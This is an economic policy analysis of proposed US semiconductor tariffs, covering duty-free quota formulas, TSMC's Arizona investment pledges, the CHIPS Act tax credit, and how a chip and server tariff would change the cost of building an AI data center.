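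SK hynix is in a weaker position. In *美 상무장관 "미국서 만들면 관세 없다"⋯반도체 관세 준비*, 황 (2026) reports that the company broke ground on August 27 on an Indiana plant costing more than $4 billion, which will package memory chips made elsewhere. If Commerce counts only fabs, SK hynix has no American capacity and no quota. 황 notes that the effect on both Korean companies will depend on which investments Washington recognizes.

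Building more in America is also harder to justify for memory than for processors. Memory makers keep costs down by concentrating production in very large clusters, while TSMC benefits from being near its American customers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. TrendForce says SK hynix could be left with too much capacity if it expanded now and the market then weakened. USTR, meanwhile, is criticizing South Korea for expanding at home. In the Section 301 case, it cited Korean government support for new chip clusters as a cause of excess capacity, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion*.

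Much of the memory for AI processors goes first to Taiwan, where TSMC or another company packages it with the processor. A quota for TSMC's chips might not cover that memory, in which case Foxconn could have an exemption for the processor and still owe duty on the memory in the same package.

A company that assembles servers in America but does not make chips would earn no quota under the formula in the Commerce fact sheet, which counts only chip capacity. The Taiwan memorandum encourages investment in electronics manufacturing services, the industry that includes Foxconn and Quanta, but an assembler could spend $1 billion on a factory in Texas and still pay the tariff on the chips it imports for that factory. A duty on the full value of finished servers would at least reward it for assembling them in Texas.

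### What counts as one chip

The Commerce fact sheet does not specify a unit for capacity. Chipmakers usually measure a factory's capacity in wafers, the silicon discs on which they make chips, but Politico's description of the August plan refers only to a volume of chips.

A rule that only counted chips would be easy to exploit. Suppose a company makes 1 million power-control chips a year in the United States, worth $2 each. At a multiple of 1.5, it could import 1.5 million chips of any kind duty-free, including $30,000 AI processors. Companies would then have more reason to make their cheapest chips in the United States, although Swarztrauber argues that a chip-for-chip rule would lead them to make their "best wares" there.

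Counting wafers would reduce the problem, because one wafer holds far more small chips than large ones. But some of the problem would remain, because a wafer of the newest processors sells for many times as much as one of older chips.

Counting by value would work better. The same company's $2 million of American production would allow $3 million of duty-free imports, or 100 AI processors. But quotas would then rise and fall with chip prices, and memory prices have been especially unstable. A company would also get extra quota simply because its American production cost more.

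Commerce could instead divide chips into types and require a company to match its imports of each type with US production of the same type. This system would be the hardest to exploit, but also the least generous to Samsung and to any company whose American fabs make older chips than its Asian ones, which for now includes TSMC.

### Companies that pledge and do not build

The company in the earlier example plans 100 units of capacity. If it got its quota but never started construction, its 250 duty-free units would still save it $62.5 million a year at a 25% tariff, or $187.5 million over three years, and a larger pledge would save it more.

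Trump said in August 2025 that the government would add up the unpaid duties in such a case and charge the company later. That would be a deterrent, but the government would probably need a signed contract or a financial guarantee from each company in advance, because customs normally settles the duty on a shipment within about a year and has limited power to reopen it afterwards. Unless the government also charged interest, the company would still gain by paying late.

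If chipmakers can transfer their quotas, it is also unclear who would owe the money. For example, Foxconn might use TSMC's exemption to import goods, and TSMC might then fail to build what it promised. Charging Foxconn would punish it for TSMC's delay, and few importers would rely on an exemption if they might be billed three years later. Charging the chipmaker would be fairer, but customs law usually holds the importer liable, so the chipmaker would have to agree by contract to pay.

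Swarztrauber would give relief only for chips a company has already made. This removes the risk of empty promises, but it gives a company nothing during the years when it spends the most. The Taiwan formula instead applies its highest multiple before the fab has made anything. A middle course would release the quota in steps as the company finishes the foundations, installs equipment and begins production. National Law Review's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) describes Taiwan's relief as depending on "verified" capacity, but the Commerce fact sheet gives no method for verifying it.

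A strict rule would also have drawbacks. Fabs run late for reasons other than bad faith, including shortages of skilled workers. Swarztrauber himself mentions setbacks at US plants subsidized under the 2022 CHIPS Act. If a company lost its quota whenever it missed a date, it might pledge less than it could build. The "approved construction period" lets Commerce set realistic deadlines and extend them when it accepts the reason for a delay.

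### Should investment in data centers count?

Cloud companies are investing far more in the United States than most chipmakers, but they are investing in data centers, which earn no chip quota. Keeping the data-center exemption in a later chip tariff, as CCIA wants, would in effect credit these companies for investing in AI infrastructure.

The administration's own policies give this some support. It granted the January exemption, and it counts investment in AI capacity toward Taiwan's $250 billion, though not in the quota formula.

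Filling a data center with Taiwanese processors does not reduce US dependence on Taiwan, and cloud companies are building data centers without any promise of a quota. If data-center spending earned full relief, the largest buyers of AI chips would have little reason to press TSMC to build in Arizona. The plan reported by the Financial Times would keep some of that pressure. Cloud companies would get relief only through a chipmaker that was building a fab, though they would not have to build one themselves.

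## Whether tariffs bring chipmaking to the United States

TSMC is the administration's best example of tariffs bringing chip factories to America. The company pledged $12 billion for Arizona in 2020 and has since raised the total to $265 billion. Tariff threats may have brought some of that money, but TSMC chose Arizona years before Trump threatened to tax its chips. Demand for AI chips and a 35% tax credit could explain most of the increase.

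The case for tariffs, as Proclamation 11002 and officials' speeches present it, has four steps:

1. Dependence on foreign chips endangers national security.
2. The market will not correct this without help.
3. A tariff, or the threat of one, makes American fabs profitable enough to build.
4. The added security is worth what the tariff costs.

### Dependence as a security risk

According to the White House text, modern weapons need chips for radar, electronic warfare and missile guidance, and all 16 of the government's critical infrastructure sectors rely on them. The Commerce Department concluded that American capacity is too low for projected defense needs. Its main figure is the share of required chips that the country fully manufactures, which is only about 10%.

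The risk is real, but the 10% figure is a poor measure of it. The figure probably leaves out American-made chips that are packaged abroad, though a packaging plant would be much easier to replace than an advanced fab. It could also rise to 20% if the United States made more cheap power-control chips, without reducing the country's dependence on Taiwan for AI processors.

The worst case is a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan. More chips from Japan or Europe would also reduce that danger, so a tariff on every country's chips is poorly targeted. The tariff might not even move orders from Taiwan to safer countries, because Taiwan's officials say they are entitled to the lowest rate Washington gives any country.

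### Would the market correct it?

Building a fab in the United States costs at least 30% more than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and up to 50% more than in China, according to Tech Times (2026). Foreign governments' incentives account for 40% to 70% of the gap. A company that pays the extra cost makes the country's chip supply safer but gets only part of the benefit, so it will probably build less in America than national security requires.

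Tech Times also cites a projection that the United States will receive 28% of the world's chip investment through 2032 with the tax credit in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American fabs. Before the law, the projected share was 9%. The projection comes from Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for the credit.

The Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* argues that most of these projects would have happened anyway. Companies' spending on building American computer, electronic and electrical factories had already risen from about $7 billion a year in early 2021 to $45 billion a year by the time the CHIPS Act became law in August 2022. Cato also cites Jack Salmon, who found that 65% of the law's grant money he could match to projects went to ones that companies had announced before the law was signed.

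These dates don't settle the question, because companies knew that Congress was discussing subsidies, and some may have announced projects early to improve their chances of getting them. Cato replies that the credit excluded spending before enactment, so companies would have received more by waiting, but they could still have announced early in the hope of winning grants. In its May 2020 announcement, TSMC referred to a commitment of support from the federal government and Arizona.

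The market is reducing some of America's dependence on Taiwan for chips, since American customers also want protection from a crisis there. The shift is slow if Taiwan's forecast is right that the United States will have only 15% of the two countries' combined most advanced capacity in 2030.

### Can a tariff make an American fab pay?

A 25% tariff may be enough to offset a 30% gap in production costs, and so may the 15% maximum that Taiwan says it has secured, because the tariff applies to a chip's price and TSMC's prices are far above its costs. TSMC's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, was 58.6% in the second quarter of 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2025).

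At that margin, chips that sell for $100 cost about $41 to make. If making them in Arizona costs 30% more, that adds about $12. A 15% duty on the same chips from Taiwan is $15, and a 25% duty is $25. On these figures, either tariff would make American production cheaper than importing. A duty-free quota would strengthen the incentive, because each additional American-made chip would also exempt some imports from duty.

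The tariff may not give TSMC enough reason to make more chips in the United States. TSMC's customers or their assemblers usually pay the duty, and TSMC is dominant enough to leave most of the cost to them unless they press it to move production or can switch to another supplier. Chips made in the United States might also face the tariff if they are packaged in Taiwan.

Some estimates of the cost gap are much larger than 30%. Recently Heard's *TSMC Is Accelerating Arizona Fab Buildout To Capitalize On AI Demand* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, puts US fab construction costs at four to five times Taiwan's. That figure may refer mainly to the building. Most of the money for an advanced fab is spent on machines, which cost roughly the same everywhere. If the building were a tenth of a Taiwanese fab's cost, quadrupling the building's cost would raise the total by 30%.

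US fabs also cost more to run, though TSMC can afford it. 24/7 Wall St. reports that the company expects its overseas fabs, including one in Japan, to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points a year at first and three to four later. AP's *Taiwan Chipmaker TSMC Pledges Another $100B to Expand U.S. Chipmaking* (2026) reports that TSMC made a profit of $22 billion on revenue of $39 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

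### TSMC's pledges

| Date | Total pledged for the US | Tariffs at the time | Other incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | No threat of a chip tariff | Promised government support |
| 2024 | $65 billion | No threat from the administration then in office | CHIPS Act grant and loans, 25% tax credit |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Trump threatening chip tariffs | The same |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | January tariff in force, wider tariff possible | 35% tax credit, trade deal with Taiwan |

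The first $65 billion of TSMC's US investment cannot be credited to chip tariffs. In *Remarks by Secretary Lutnick on TSMC Investment Announcement*, from March 2025, Lutnick said that a $6 billion grant under President Biden had "encouraged" that investment. He attributed the next $100 billion to the company's wish to avoid tariffs.

PC Gamer's *Trump gave global chipmaking leader TSMC an offer it could not refuse* quotes Trump saying that all he did was tell TSMC it would pay a "big tax" of 25% to perhaps 100% if it didn't build in America. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, denied that the company was building there because of US pressure. He said American customers wanted more chips and had booked the Arizona plant's output through 2027, including output from lines still under construction, according to Taipei Times (2025).

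Both men had reasons for their accounts. Trump wanted credit, and Wei had to reassure people in Taiwan that the company was not giving in to Washington. The timing partly supports Trump's account. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *Trump, Tariffs, Taiwan & Chips* says the announcement appears to have delayed the tariffs he had threatened on Taiwanese chips.

The July 2026 pledge is harder to attribute to a tariff threat, because Greer had said in May that no new chip tariffs were imminent. The Commerce Department, in a statement published by its standards agency, NIST (2026), nevertheless presents the extra $100 billion as a result of January's trade deal with Taiwan. In the same statement, Wei thanks the administration and says the money is for "strong multi-year demand" from American customers.

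TSMC's Arizona pledge came during a wider expansion. AP reports that on the same day the company raised its worldwide investment budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and that it was also adding fabs in Taiwan and Japan. Morningstar analysts linked the larger budget to the largest cloud companies' plans to spend more. They saw the pledge as a sign of lasting demand that also "doubles as a hedge" against tariffs and geopolitical risk, which seems the most plausible reading.

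Demand explains why TSMC needs more fabs, but doesn't fully explain why it would build them in an expensive place like Arizona. American customers may want Arizona chips partly because they expect to owe duty on Taiwanese ones. If so, Wei could be right that his customers asked for the fabs, and Trump could be right that tariffs were a reason.

Another problem with using the trade deal as evidence is that Taiwan's promise of $250 billion in investment largely repeated existing plans, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC considers an additional $100 billion investment into Arizona fabs*. Lutnick counted about $100 billion that TSMC had already committed.

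### The December 4 ceremony

On December 4, 2026, Trump and Wei broke ground on the fifth phase of TSMC's Arizona campus. AFP (2026) reports that Wei recalled the company's earlier pledges and said, "Today I'm here to announce another 100 billion". Trump then put TSMC's total at $365 billion.

TSMC told reporters afterwards that its planned investment was still $265 billion. Wei's "another 100 billion" was the money he had announced in July, so the $365 billion figure, which Hindustan Times and other outlets repeated, counts it twice.

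AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* reports that Trump corrected Lutnick for using the lower number and that Wei joked, "Every time you meet with POTUS, you need to add $100 billion." The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports in *Инвестициите на TSMC в Аризона ще са 265 млрд. долара* that a White House official stood by $365 billion when asked about the discrepancy.

Even the $265 billion is a loose commitment, because TSMC has no timeline for spending it, as AP notes. The sum is more than four times the company's worldwide investment budget for 2026. If TSMC spent a third of that budget in Arizona every year, it would take about 13 years to spend $265 billion.

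TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020, during Trump's first term, when there was no chip tariff and two years before the CHIPS Act. Trump was therefore wrong to credit his tariffs for the decision to build there, and The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom* is wrong that Biden's CHIPS Act initially spurred the project. The same article cites a Bloomberg Economics analysis that found many of the White House's investment totals were smaller than claimed or lacked key details.

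### The grant, the loans and the tax credit

In November 2024, the Biden administration finalized a CHIPS Act award to TSMC of up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The grants equaled about 10% of the $65 billion TSMC then planned to spend.

The tax credit is worth more. The Cato Institute, using figures from January 2025, estimates TSMC's potential credit at $16.25 billion, or 25% of $65 billion. In 2025, Congress raised the rate to 35% for projects that enter service after that year. A company that owes too little tax to use the whole credit can receive the rest in cash.

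The four additional plants that TSMC announced in July 2026 cost an average of $25 billion each. If all of that qualified, the credit would be $8.75 billion per plant. If a $25 billion plant in the United States cost 30% more than one in Taiwan, the difference would be about $5.8 billion. The credit could more than cover that, but higher running costs would remain.

Companies can claim the credit only if construction begins by December 31, 2026. Congress had not extended the deadline by late November. The Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) says a government funding bill due by December 11 could include an extension, which the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee both support. Congress could also let the credit lapse and restore it retroactively in 2027.

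The deadline gives TSMC a strong reason, unrelated to tariffs, to start work on the fifth phase in December. To meet it, a company must either begin significant physical work, such as pouring a foundation, or incur at least 5% of the property's cost, according to Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near*. Clearing the site and signing contracts do not count. A project that starts in time can enter service up to 10 years later, as long as work continues.

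In July 2025, TSMC's Wei cited the credit's increase to 35% as an example of the government support behind the company's expansion, 24/7 Wall St. reports. TSMC also bargains over much smaller incentives. It has told Texas officials that a property tax reduction would be a deciding factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab there, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). But that claim concerns the choice between Texas and other places, and companies always have a reason to tell officials that a tax break is decisive.

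Cato's argument that companies would have built anyway weakens the case for the tariff as much as the case for the credit. If AI demand was enough to bring TSMC's fabs to Arizona, neither policy was necessary.

### Slow construction and missing parts of the supply chain

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later. The second is due to start in the third quarter of 2027, according to the Korea Times. At the pace of the first fab, the plants announced in July 2026 would open around the beginning of 2031, two years after Trump leaves office. Until then, a tariff on the imported chips that their output is meant to replace would raise costs without much new American supply.

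Wafers made in a US fab must also be packaged before they become finished chips. TSMC's Arizona fab already produces wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the Cato Institute reports. If those wafers go to Taiwan for packaging, the processors are not "fully" made in America and do not add to the 10% figure. TSMC's Arizona plan includes 10 fabs and two advanced packaging plants, but the packaging plants have not opened yet.

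Memory is another gap, because Micron's main competitors still have no memory fabs in the United States. If a crisis cut off Asian suppliers, Arizona's fabs could be making processors without enough memory chips to go with them.

Tariffs could also make American fabs more expensive. The January tariff does not cover chipmaking machines, but a later one could, because the security finding includes them. Rhodium Group's *Trump Has A Bold Vision for Artificial Intelligence. Tariffs Could Wreck It* says an advanced American fab has to import some of its machines, including those that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing circuit patterns onto wafers and others from Japan's Tokyo Electron. The research firm warns that high tariffs on such inputs would destroy the credibility of companies' investment pledges.

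Suppose a $25 billion fab needs $10 billion of imported machines. A 25% duty on those machines would add $2.5 billion to the cost, more than a quarter of the fab's tax credit. Intel would benefit from a tariff on its foreign rivals' chips, but one of its executives asked Congress at a House hearing in April to exempt the machines, especially those that America doesn't make (Broadband Breakfast, *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race*, 2026). Trump could easily avoid this problem by taxing chips but not the machines.

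### Would a lasting tariff work better?

Supporters of a tariff can reply that TSMC's pledges show only what threats achieve, and that an actual tariff would do more. A company can respond to a threat by announcing plans with no timetable, but that wouldn't avoid a permanent duty, which applies to every shipment until production moves.

A lasting tariff would also address a weakness of subsidies. Grants and tax credits help pay for a fab, but the higher cost of running it in the United States continues for decades. A chipmaker may therefore build its next plant in Asia unless the government offers another subsidy. A tariff would keep favoring American production without more money from Congress.

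This argument is sound as economics, and the earlier calculation suggests that even a 15% duty could be large enough, but it is hard to make the tariff last. A later president could end or change a Section 232 tariff by proclamation, and Trump rewrote his own metals duties after less than a year. A company planning a fab for 2031 has to guess what the next president will do, so it may give more weight to a tax credit that it can secure by starting construction this month.

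Congress could make the tariff more durable by putting it into law, but the incoming Democratic majorities seem unlikely to do so.

### Is the gain worth the cost?

A tariff's main advantage over the tax credit is that it raises government revenue. The Cato Institute estimates that making the credit permanent could cost between $125 billion and $325 billion over 10 years. But a tariff moves much of the cost to people who buy chips and electronics. The damage to the wider economy would depend heavily on how much the tariff slowed data-center construction.

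A broad tariff is hard to justify on military needs alone. The armed forces use a small share of the country's chips, and the Pentagon could contract with a few American fabs or build stockpiles without a tax on laptops. The case for a tariff is stronger for power grids, hospitals and telephone networks, which use far more chips than the Pentagon could reasonably buy for them.

The first domestic fabs probably add more security than later ones. Going from no advanced production to enough for essential services could prevent a disaster, while further capacity would mostly protect ordinary commercial sales. The government has not published an estimate of how much capacity the country needs in an emergency, so it is impossible to tell whether a tariff would provide too little security or too much.

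### How to tell whether a tariff caused a pledge

The best evidence would be a company's plans from before the tariff threat, but those are not public. If TSMC's board had already chosen sites and dates for the later Arizona fabs by the end of 2024, the threat added little.

The next best measure is the American share of a company's capacity. If demand alone drove TSMC's decisions, its fabs in Taiwan and Arizona would tend to grow together, whereas a tariff should raise Arizona's share. In April 2025, when TSMC had pledged $165 billion, it expected about 30% of its most advanced capacity to be in Arizona. Politico gave the same percentage in August 2026, after the pledge had risen to $265 billion. If both figures were current when published, the extra $100 billion kept pace with growth elsewhere but did not raise Arizona's share. However, Politico may have repeated the older figure.

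Other chipmakers could provide clearer evidence than TSMC, because AI demand gives TSMC a reason to expand almost everywhere. Suppose a maker of ordinary car or appliance chips faced weak demand and had no plans for an American fab, but started building one soon after a tariff took effect. That would be hard to explain without the tariff, especially if similar companies that were exempt did not build.

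The end of the tax credit may offer another test. If Congress lets it lapse and TSMC still starts new Arizona fabs in 2027 with no wider tariff in force, demand was probably enough. If TSMC pauses new starts and resumes only after a tariff takes effect, the administration will have much better evidence than it has now that tariffs bring chipmaking to the United States.

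## What the tariff would add to the cost of an AI data center

A 25% tariff on chips and servers would add about $7.8 billion, or 16%, to the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center if the owner bore the whole duty. A tariff on loose chips alone would add about $1.3 billion. The hardest part to predict is how much of the duty Nvidia and other chip sellers would absorb by cutting their prices.

### Where the money goes

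Companies usually describe a data center's size by the electricity it can draw. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, ten times the minimum for the data-center exemption. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimate that a one-gigawatt data center filled with Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, costs $47.3 billion (Rasgon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Value Chain*). They priced the parts of one rack, a cabinet that holds 72 AI processors, at $9.1 million in total, and calculated that a gigawatt could power 3,557 racks.

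| Part of the data center | Cost ($ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 14.7 | 31% |
| Memory | 6.7 | 14% |
| Storage in the racks | 4.6 | 10% |
| Networking | 4.5 | 10% |
| Rack frames, cooling, power supply and other parts | 1.8 | 4% |
| Electrical and cooling equipment outside the racks | 11.2 | 24% |
| Land and building | 3.8 | 8% |

The racks account for $32.3 billion, or 68%. In Bernstein's 2025 estimates, the largest items outside the racks were generators and turbines at about 6% of the total, transformers at 5%, and battery backup and cooling at 4% each, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

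Other estimates of the total vary widely. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, uses $38 billion per gigawatt of power reaching the computing equipment. Epoch's figure is typically $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, the measure Bernstein uses. Its cost model also assumes the older Blackwell racks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that a gigawatt costs $50 billion including land, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. He was promoting a system that gets data centers running sooner, and a higher cost would make delays look worse.

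The estimates agree much better on proportions. Servers and networks make up $26 billion of Epoch's $38 billion, which is also 68%.

Estimates of the dollar cost differ partly because of memory prices. Bernstein expects the fast memory beside each processor to rise from about $17 per gigabyte to $53 in 2027, when Vera Rubin ships in volume. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reports a lower estimate of what cloud companies pay. The two rack prices differ by $1.3 million, which would change a 25% duty by about $320,000 per rack. Buyers would owe more duty if memory prices rose.

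### The chip industry's study of a server rack

The Semiconductor Industry Association and the consulting firm Deloitte studied a leading AI rack through a "virtual teardown", which normally means listing and valuing a product's parts without dismantling it. They found that chips account for more than 95% of the value of the rack's contents and more than half of the capital cost of an AI data center, I-Connect007 reports.

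The rack has over 4,500 packaged chips, made from about 20,000 separate pieces of silicon, according to EMSNow's *Powering AI*. Most are inexpensive parts for jobs such as regulating power, and together they make up about 10% of the chips' total value. Processors, memory and other expensive chips make up the rest.

The 95% figure looks a little high. In Bernstein's breakdown, the frame, cooling, power supply, cables, backplanes and miscellaneous parts make up 12% of the rack's price, which leaves at most 88% for chips. Some of those parts contain chips, so the two studies may count chips differently. With either figure, a duty on a rack's chips alone would cost nearly as much as a duty on the whole rack.

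The "more than half" figure is easier to support. Processors, memory and storage make up 55% of Bernstein's total, and CSIS independently puts the share at 54%. The association expects up to $2.8 trillion of the more than $4 trillion spent on data centers through 2028 to go to chips, which implies an even higher share.

### The formula and a one-gigawatt example

Four numbers multiplied together give the percentage that a tariff adds to the cost of a data center:

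added cost = computing share × imported share × tariff rate × pass-through

The computing share is the part of total spending that goes to the kind of goods the tariff covers. The imported share is the part of that spending that goes to goods that owe duty when they enter the country. Pass-through is the part of the duty that the data center's owner ends up paying.

Suppose the owner of Bernstein's $47.3 billion data center buys 80% of its racks fully assembled from abroad, and the other 20% from American plants that import all their chips. CSIS estimates that roughly 80% of the chips the United States imports arrive inside other goods, so this split is plausible, though the figure for AI racks could be quite different. Suppose also that suppliers pass the full tariff on to the owner, and that the customs value equals the price the owner pays.

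| Design | Computing share | Imported share | Rate | Added cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose chips only | 55% | 20% | 25% | $1.3 billion | 3% |
| Chips and servers | 68% | 96% | 25% | $7.8 billion | 16% |
| Chips and servers, lower rate | 68% | 96% | 15% | $4.7 billion | 10% |

Under the first design, the duty applies only to the $5.2 billion of chips that go to American assembly plants. The actual figure might be lower, because AI processors usually arrive already mounted on boards.

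The second design adds the $25.8 billion of finished racks, which brings the taxable total to $31 billion. The result is close to the 15.6% that CCIA calculates for the same rate. The duty would equal about six years of electricity for a gigawatt, which Bernstein puts at about $1.3 billion a year even at an expensive 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The third design uses a 15% tariff, the maximum Taiwan says it has secured for its chips. A data center would get the full saving only if the same limit applied to servers from Mexico and memory from South Korea.

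### Which input matters most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so cutting any one of them by a tenth cuts the added cost by a tenth. Some inputs could plausibly change more than others. This table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, starting from the $7.8 billion case.

| Input | Range | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Loose chips only, or chips and servers | $1.3 billion to $7.8 billion |
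| Pass-through | 50% to 100% | $3.9 billion to $7.8 billion |
| Tariff rate | 15% to 25% | $4.7 billion to $7.8 billion |
| Imported share | 60% to 96% | $4.8 billion to $7.8 billion |
| Computing share | 63% to 68% | $7.2 billion to $7.8 billion |

The added cost depends most on what the tariff covers, and a full exemption for data centers would reduce it to zero. The computing share matters least, though it gets much of the attention in published estimates. The 63% in the table is Bernstein's figure for a Blackwell data center. The 60% for imports is CSIS's average for all the chips America uses and is probably much too low for AI processors.

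The tariff would add the same percentage to the cost of a data center whatever its total price. At Epoch's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, a 16% increase would be $4.9 billion.

A duty-free quota would lower the tariff bill, but perhaps by less than data-center owners hope. Even if TSMC's quota covered every processor in the example, and customs subtracted their value from each rack's taxable value, the owner would still owe $4.1 billion in tariffs on the memory, storage and other parts.

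A tariff on everything that contains a chip could also apply to the electrical and cooling equipment outside the racks. If half of that $11.2 billion of equipment were imported, a 25% duty would add another $1.4 billion. Some of the building is already subject to metals duties. CSIS finds that these fall mainly on structural steel and cooling units, while the government specifically excluded processor boards and server racks.

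### The two CSIS analyses

CSIS published its first estimate in August 2025, the week Trump proposed a 100% tariff on chips. In *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, the economist Philip Luck warned that the price of AI servers could rise by as much as 75%. A 100% tariff would have that effect if imported chips made up three-quarters of a server's cost and buyers paid the full duty.

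Luck also estimated that "current and proposed" tariffs could add $75 billion to $100 billion in costs over five years. This estimate probably reflects mostly the tariffs on metals and individual countries that were already in force or announced. A 100% chip tariff would add many times more to a $3 trillion buildout, because chips account for more than half of server costs. Trump never imposed the 100% tariff, so neither number is an estimate of what the August 2026 plan would cost.

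The second analysis, a longer brief from 2026, is more relevant. CCIA, whose members would pay much of the tariff, helped fund it. The brief starts with $2.7 trillion of planned US data-center investment by 2030 and considers rates of 25%, 50% and 100% under four scenarios. At 100%, its results are:

- Scenario A, a tariff on all chips and products containing them, adds $1.44 trillion, or 53.3%.
- Scenario B exempts chips but not products containing them, which cuts the burden by only about 20%.
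- Scenario C exempts Taiwan and adds $379 billion.
- Scenario D exempts companies that manufacture in the United States or have pledged to, and adds very little.

Scenario B is the most useful for judging the August plan, because it shows how little an exemption for loose chips would help. About 80% of the burden would remain, roughly $1.15 trillion at a 100% rate and $290 billion at 25%. Similarly, in the one-gigawatt example, exempting loose chips lowers the duty from $7.8 billion to $6.5 billion, a saving of 17%. CSIS expects this design to encourage companies to build servers in America, but says the change would take years.

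The other dollar figures need correcting. According to the brief, the United States imports 60% of the chips it uses, but the total for Scenario A is calculated as if every chip were imported. Counting only imported chips would reduce that total from $1.44 trillion to about $860 billion. At a 25% rate, the increase would be 8% instead of 13%. For data centers, the higher figure may still be closer to the truth, since hardly any finished AI processors are made entirely in America.

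Scenario C contains a plainer error. The brief subtracts Taiwan's 44.2% from the 60% of chips that are imported, which leaves 15.8% subject to the tariff. A 100% tariff on that share should raise total chip spending by 15.8%, but the brief doubles this to 31.6%. Using the brief's figure of $1.2 trillion in chip spending, a 100% tariff should add $190 billion and a 25% tariff $47 billion. Both amounts may be too high because, as the brief acknowledges, Taiwan probably supplies a larger share of data-center chips than of chips in general.

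Scenario D resembles the "no charge" promise of August 2025. It does not represent the Taiwan formula well, because that formula gives Nvidia and the cloud companies no quota.

### Who would bear the duty

Chip sellers, server makers, cloud companies or cloud customers could pay for the tariff. Chip sellers have the most room to absorb it. Bernstein uses a reported price of $55,000 for each Nvidia Rubin processor. Techflie's *Why Nvidia Is Worth 5 Trillion* (2025), a blog post based on earlier Bernstein estimates, puts Nvidia's gross margin at about 70%. At that margin, each processor would cost about $16,500 to produce.

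Nvidia could keep an American buyer's total at $55,000 by cutting its price to $44,000, since the 25% duty would add $11,000. Its gross profit on the processor would fall from $38,500 to $27,500, which is still 62.5% of the new price and a higher margin than most manufacturers earn. Nvidia can afford this cut, but it will make it only if it would otherwise lose sales.

Server makers could absorb little of the tariff. Foxconn's parent company, Hon Hai, had a gross margin of 6.2% in 2025, and Quanta had 7%, according to Bernstein. At 6%, the gross profit on a $9.1 million rack is about $550,000, while a 25% duty is $2.3 million. An assembler that was legally the importer would have to recover most of the duty from its customer or from Nvidia. Even Dell's wider margin of about 20% would not cover the duty.

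Luck wrote in 2025 that the largest cloud companies, with their huge cash reserves, might absorb higher prices for a while, but that small AI labs could not. That argument is weaker now. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They could still pay the duty, but they would have to borrow more of the money or find savings elsewhere.

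Data center operators could also try to recover the duty from customers. In Epoch's cost model, the annual cost of servers, including a return on the money invested, is about 24% of their price, so a $7.8 billion duty would add $1.9 billion a year. Huang says a one-gigawatt data center can earn about $40 billion a year, in which case raising prices by 5% would cover the added cost. With half that revenue, prices would have to rise by 9%. Competition from data centers abroad, which would not pay the duty, could prevent American operators from raising prices that much. A company such as Meta, which uses most of its computing itself, has no cloud customers to charge and would have to accept lower profits or earn more from advertising.

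### How a shortage affects the answer

During a shortage, a company has little reason to cut its price to keep a customer, even if it sells far above cost, because other customers are waiting to buy. ITIF argues that American companies also cannot simply switch to domestic suppliers. Buyers would therefore probably bear most of the tariff.

Memory prices give some support to this view. ITIF says the price of random-access memory rose by 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* also reports that Bernstein expects Nvidia to pay about $48 per gigabyte for the newest fast memory in 2027 and charge its customers $53. If Nvidia treated a tariff the same way, it would pass on more than the full duty. But Bernstein's figures are a forecast, and higher memory prices affect buyers everywhere, while a US tariff would affect only American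 buyers.

A shortage can also shift the cost of the tariff to the seller. If Nvidia cannot make more processors this year and already charges the most that buyers will pay, it would have to lower its price to offset the tariff or find other customers.

How much of the duty American buyers bear depends partly on what Nvidia could earn by selling the same processor abroad. If European buyers would pay the same $55,000 for every processor that Americans declined, Nvidia would have no reason to give Americans a discount, and they would pay $68,750 including the 25% duty. But Europe might lack the power supplies and buildings to use that many. If Nvidia had to cut its price to $48,000 to sell the extra processors there, it would earn just as much by charging an American buyer $48,000, which comes to $60,000 with the duty. The American would then bear $5,000 of the $12,000 duty, a pass-through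 of 42%.

American companies buy such a large share of the world's AI processors that Nvidia probably could not sell all of those processors elsewhere without cutting prices. But it could sell some elsewhere, and it may have been charging less than buyers would pay to keep long-term customers. If so, it could raise prices and blame the tariff. It seems plausible that buyers would pay between about half and all of the tariff on processors.

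The added cost could change over time. A buyer whose fixed-price contract makes the supplier responsible for duties would pay nothing extra until the contract ended, while a buyer whose contract passes duties on would pay immediately. The January tariff provides little evidence about these effects because it doesn't apply to most of the servers that American data centers buy.

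## Whether costlier hardware would slow the building of AI data centers

A 25% tariff on chips and servers would probably slow data-center building in the United States, but nobody has measured by how much. The most detailed forecast comes from CCIA, which predicted in June 2026 that builders would cancel, delay or move abroad about 20% of their planned spending. CCIA based that figure on its guesses about how different companies would react. Shortages of power and memory could make the effect much smaller at first.

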